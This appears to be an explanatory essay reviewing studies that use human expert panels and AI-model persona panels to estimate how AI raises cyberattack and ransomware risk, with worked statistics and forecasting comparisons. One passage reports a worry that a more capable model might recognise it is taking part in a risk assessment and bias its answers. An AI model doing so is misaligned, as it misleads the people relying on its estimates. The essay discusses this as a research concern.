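The groups had settled on different arguments. Members of Group A thought that many gangs have little technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of Group B thought that a competition puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, whereas a real operation involves many problems that depend on one another. They added that getting good work out of an AI model is itself a rare skill. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles won't help. That seems right, because both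 groups could watch an AI solve every puzzle in the set and keep their views.

### What two small groups can show

The gap is very weak statistical evidence. Five people can be divided into a group of three and a group of two in ten ways, so if group membership made no difference, the two lowest answers on the hardest puzzle would still both have ended up in Group B one time in ten. Even a perfect split between groups this small can't be stronger evidence than that. The members of each group also talked to one another throughout, so it is more realistic to count two opinions than five.

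The discussions may have helped create the gap. On the fourth puzzle, the three members of Group A first wrote 40%, 55% and 60%, then 55%, 60% and 60% after five minutes of discussion. The two members of Group B went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. Estimates within each group moved closer together, while the gap between the groups' means grew from 18 percentage points to 25. On the last puzzle, a member of Group B noted that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to how closely it resembled a real network.

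The workshop shows that agreement within a single panel is little reason to trust its estimate. For the hardest puzzle, Group A's estimate was 72%, with its experts no more than five percentage points apart, while Group B's experts all agreed on 38%. If the organisers had run only one group, someone using its estimate in a risk model would have had no warning that a similar group, recruited in the same way and meeting on the same day, would give an estimate roughly half or twice as large.

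The groups ranked the five cases almost identically, but this may owe more to the order of the questions than to anyone's judgment. The organisers had presented the puzzles in order of difficulty, with the times attached, and some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate at each step. The one exception, a slight fall in Group A's mean at the third puzzle, is more informative, because one member thought that puzzle was tedious rather than demanding. Presenting the puzzles in random order would be an easy way to test how much of the ranking reflects the experts' own judgment.

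Both groups also started from the same 25%, so they would share any error in that figure. Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's answers, the lower of the two sets, as a conservative lower bound, but those answers could still be too high.

Some of the disagreement may come from ambiguity in the question. Experts asked how well the company was defended, how long the gang had, and how skilled it was at using AI. It was also unclear whether the AI solved the hardest puzzle every time or had solved it once. The organisers noticed that people were making different assumptions about these points and recommend much more detailed scenarios.

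### From one step to a whole attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of attack. Human experts gave estimates for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's data and demand payment. To estimate the yearly damage, the analysts multiply the number of gangs, the attempts each gang makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attack.

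Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Under the IDEA protocol, they gave a best guess, limits and a stated confidence for each estimate, then met online with superforecasters as facilitators and repeated the whole exercise.

The analysts fitted a curve to each set of answers. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they used a PERT distribution, whose mean is

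(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 gangs, with limits of 10 and 100. The mean is then (10 + 80 + 100) / 6, or about 32, well above the best guess, because the range extends much further upwards than downwards. (The analysts adjusted the limits to fit the confidence each expert had stated.)

To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that person's curves, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. This keeps each person's opinions together, so if an expert expects both more gangs and more damage per attack, those high values tend to be multiplied together. It also preserves extreme views. The human panel's mean for total damage was above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very large values strongly affected the mean.

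The stated ranges varied a lot in quality. An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's has some reason to be less sure and should give a wider range. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert's ranges followed this pattern, using a correlation that would be 1 if they followed it perfectly. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They measure consistency with the other experts rather than calibration, because the whole group may be wrong. Some answers were odd whether or not the group was right. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

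For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model prompted to answer as five different specialists. They also ran it on the ransomware case to compare its answers with the experts'. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI's.

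Modest differences can easily multiply into a gap of that size. If the AI panel is 50% lower on the number of gangs, the attempts and the damage, and 6% lower on each of six steps, its total is

0.5³ × 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.086

of the human panel's, or nearly 12 times lower. A second panel that seems to agree on most of the individual factors can therefore disagree completely about the risk.

Narrow ranges also produced some strange results. For two kinds of attack, the AI's estimates implied that criminals with today's AI would do less damage than criminals without it. The AI wrote that unreliable tools can hinder an attacker, but part of the drop came from calculating means from narrow ranges. In the example above, if the AI panel's best guess rises from 20 gangs to 21 but its limits are only 15 and 30, the mean is 21.5, a third lower than before. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact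 numbers for decisions.

### AI models on questions with known answers

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) examined AI panels more thoroughly. (Fritz had also worked on the ransomware study.) Each panel consisted of one AI model with five personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. In the full procedure, the personas go through a Delphi process, and the model also writes the summary between rounds. They mainly studied OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and ran some tests on three models that anyone can download.

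The researchers first tested the panel on questions with known answers, because the true answers to questions about attackers are unknown. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks, including Cybench, that have published success rates for many AI systems. They hid one system's result, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing number. The two main models' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real results and were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the remaining systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

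The models' memory of the results doesn't seem to explain this. Two of the benchmarks came out after the main models' training data ended. When the researchers asked the models to recall the Cybench results without giving them any other scores, the errors were 13 and 19 points, around three or four times as large as before.

The models' point estimates were also well calibrated, but their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. For example, if a panel predicts 30% for two systems that actually score 25% and 35%, its predictions are right on average, but a range of 27% to 33% misses both scores. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat the ranges as confidence intervals. The human experts had to be at least 50% sure of any range they gave, but on the worst benchmark the AI panels' ranges contained the true value less than half the time.

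The second test checked whether the estimates responded to evidence. With the names of the systems and benchmarks hidden, the correlations on Cybench and another benchmark, CyberGym, were −0.22 and −0.40. With everything visible, they rose to 0.97 and 0.92. The negative correlations make the estimates look worse than they were, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. Anyone who simply guesses that average will therefore guess too low for the best systems and too high for the worst. Most of the improvement came from revealing the names of the AI systems, while descriptions of the benchmarks made little difference.

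These successes are real, but the questions were of a fairly easy kind. A model that can rank AI systems by strength can place a missing score between its neighbours. The largest errors on CyberGym came when the hidden system was better than all those shown, so the panel had to extrapolate. The questions about criminals with better AI than anyone has yet used all require extrapolation too.

### Agreement with the human panels

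Lorenz and Fritz then gave the AI panels the questions from the 2025 workshop, whose results came out after both models' training data ended. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 points, much less than Group B's had. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 12.8 points, mostly because they were higher.

GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from Group A's on average, and Group A's were 16.6 points from Group B's, so GPT-5.1's must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B's. If the organisers had recruited only Group B, the same AI estimates would have looked like a failure. The result shows that GPT-5.1 can closely approximate the answers of one plausible group of experts, but not that this was the right group to match.

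The largest disagreement was over the third puzzle. The AI panels gave the gang a 51% to 61% chance, while the human groups gave 39% and 30%. Some experts had suspected the puzzle's long solving time overstated its difficulty, and the AI panels may have relied on that time more heavily than the experts did.

On the ransomware questions, the AI panels mostly gave probabilities close to the experts' but different quantities. The table gives the medians for the most capable level of AI. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

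| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Both AI panels wrote about the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited supply of targets, so their reasons don't explain why one estimate is nearly 19 times the other. Claude Opus 4.1's estimate was far above the human experts' here, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, was below the experts in the earlier study. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models, but an organiser who had tried only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which way AI panels err.

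The AI panels also repeated the 2018 ice-sheet exercise. For 2050 under high warming, both gave a median of about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the experts' 120. For 2300, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to the experts, with a median 2.6 times that of GPT-5.1. The original study was published in 2019 and may well be in the models' training data, but they evidently weren't just repeating its numbers.

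Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 measurements of ice loss made since 2018, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the median fell from 1,178 millimetres to 941. The new data covered only a few years, during which the ice sheets together had added about 0.4 millimetres more to sea level than they would have on their earlier trend. It isn't obvious that so little evidence should lower a forecast for 2300 by that much. Lorenz and Fritz present the change as a demonstration that organisers can update an old study without reconvening the experts, and don't claim that its size is right.

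The main appeal of AI-model panels is that they are cheaper and faster than human ones. Rerunning the 2025 workshop with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, while the human experts who could accept payment received $200 each. The ransomware questions took 11 minutes and cost $10.94, whereas Murray and colleagues say such a study takes weeks or months with experts.

### An ambiguous question about ransom

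On one ransomware question, both AI panels gave answers far below the experts'. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. Read literally, this includes victims who pay nothing, so the figure without AI is 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000. Four of the five personas in each AI panel started from that number, while the human experts started from $550,000.

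Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question to ask about victims who pay, and every persona's estimates then started close to $550,000. GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the experts' at every level of AI ability, but Claude Opus 4.1's estimates still rose to 1.7 times the experts' at the top level.

The second panel revealed a fault in the question, as the second ice-sheet workshop had in 2018, but only because the two panels interpreted the question differently.

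It isn't clear that the human experts interpreted the question better than the AI panels. Lorenz and Fritz treat $550,000 as the correct starting point, but the AI panels arguably followed the wording more closely. The experts' figure is right for the risk model only if the model accounts for non-payers at another stage; otherwise it is more than three times too high. In a case like this, judging an AI panel by its agreement with people could penalise it for a correct answer.

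The second round made the results worse. One persona on the Claude Opus 4.1 panel had started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After the summary showed that this was unusually high, it lowered its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. A GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its estimate and suggested that the others had confused two quantities. On the Claude panel, feedback meant to help correct mistakes nearly removed the one answer that matched what the organisers meant.

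### Five personas, one model

Most of the variety in a panel of five expert personas comes from the underlying model. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model were 2.4 points apart in the first round, while the same persona on different models was 4.8 points apart. After the personas had seen the summary, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the security specialists in the workshop questions with five identical superforecaster personas, the estimates moved by only 2 or 3 points.

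Five personas that end up half a point apart are more like one respondent asked five times than a panel, so their agreement doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at the disagreement between different models. That is better, but it still misses errors that the models share.

Models from different companies may share many errors. They learn from much of the same text, including security reports, academic papers and the published opinions of the kind of people who sit on expert panels. If most specialists have published overestimates of how often some step of an attack succeeds, an AI panel and a new human panel will both tend to repeat the mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. An AI panel can still help find misread questions and arithmetic errors, because finding them doesn't require independent knowledge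 of the world.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report similar worries from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants were interested in AI panels because people who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce and expensive. But the report warns of circularity, since AI systems would be estimating the risks posed by systems like themselves. A more capable model might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. Even an accurate AI panel might have less authority with policymakers than a human one.

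The report recommends comparing different models first and different prompts second, which fits what Lorenz and Fritz found. It also notes that most risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. With ten factors, as in the ransomware study, there are 45 pairs to consider. Murray and Papadatos, who worked on both cyberattack studies, are among the report's co-authors, so the report isn't an outside assessment of their method.

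Organisers could measure some of the error shared by the human and model panels by testing models on questions where the published consensus later proved wrong. Models trained before the correction have learned the mistake if they give the old answer, but they add independent information if they are more accurate than the experts were at the time.

### Near the best human forecasters, on some questions

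The case for AI panels has grown stronger in 2026 because AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The benchmark combines questions generated from economic and other data with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July, a system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions for the first time. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

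Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an obvious interest in the matter, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* points to market questions that a system could answer from sports or climate records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also argues that nobody has established whether the best systems are making their own forecasts or adjusting the market's price. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying is a reasonable concern, but a system would have no price to copy for a cyberattack question that no market covers.

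The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest between AI systems and its own professional forecasters. In early 2026, 173 AI systems answered 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more AI systems to a panel does not necessarily improve its forecasts.

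These results make it hard to dismiss an AI panel as a poor imitation of a human one, but they cover only questions that had answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions and asks how far the skill carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions about what will happen if something else does. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The specialists Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

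The questions about cyberattacks are conditional too, because forecasters estimate how likely a gang is to succeed if it has an AI that can solve a certain puzzle. They are also about the effects of AI progress, and Alexander thinks the usual forecasting methods fail on that subject. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Alexander reports that people and machines have both underestimated AI every year, though some experts deny that there is a general problem. If he is right, the AI forecasters have the same bias as the people they would be checking.

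Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing some of these skills with a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to measure how likely each outcome is and what the change caused. This lets them score AI forecasts on conditional and causal questions directly. The game is much simpler than the world, but a system that does worse on conditional questions even in the game is unlikely to do better on questions about criminals.

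### Turning the question into one with an answer

Researchers could also test the disputed step directly. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model with controlled trials that compare people who have AI help with people who don't. Suppose that 30 teams with roughly the skills of a criminal gang attempted the step on an isolated practice network, using an AI that could solve the hardest of the five puzzles. About 22 teams should succeed if Group A's 72% is right, and about 11 if Group B's 38% is right. If researchers sided with Group A after 17 or more successes and with Group B otherwise, they would choose wrongly only 2% or 3% of the time. Another 30 teams without AI would provide a check on the 25% that both groups assumed.

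Members of Group B could fairly object that a practice network is still tidier than a real company. Before the trial, the organisers would need to agree with people from both groups on the set-up and on what counts as success. They could then ask human and AI panels to predict the results, and score each panel on a question much closer to the real one than a benchmark or an election.

Murray and colleagues explain in the ransomware study that such trials are expensive, that they can test only existing AI, and that nobody can recruit a government's best hackers for them. Estimates for those attackers and for more capable AI would still depend on judgment.
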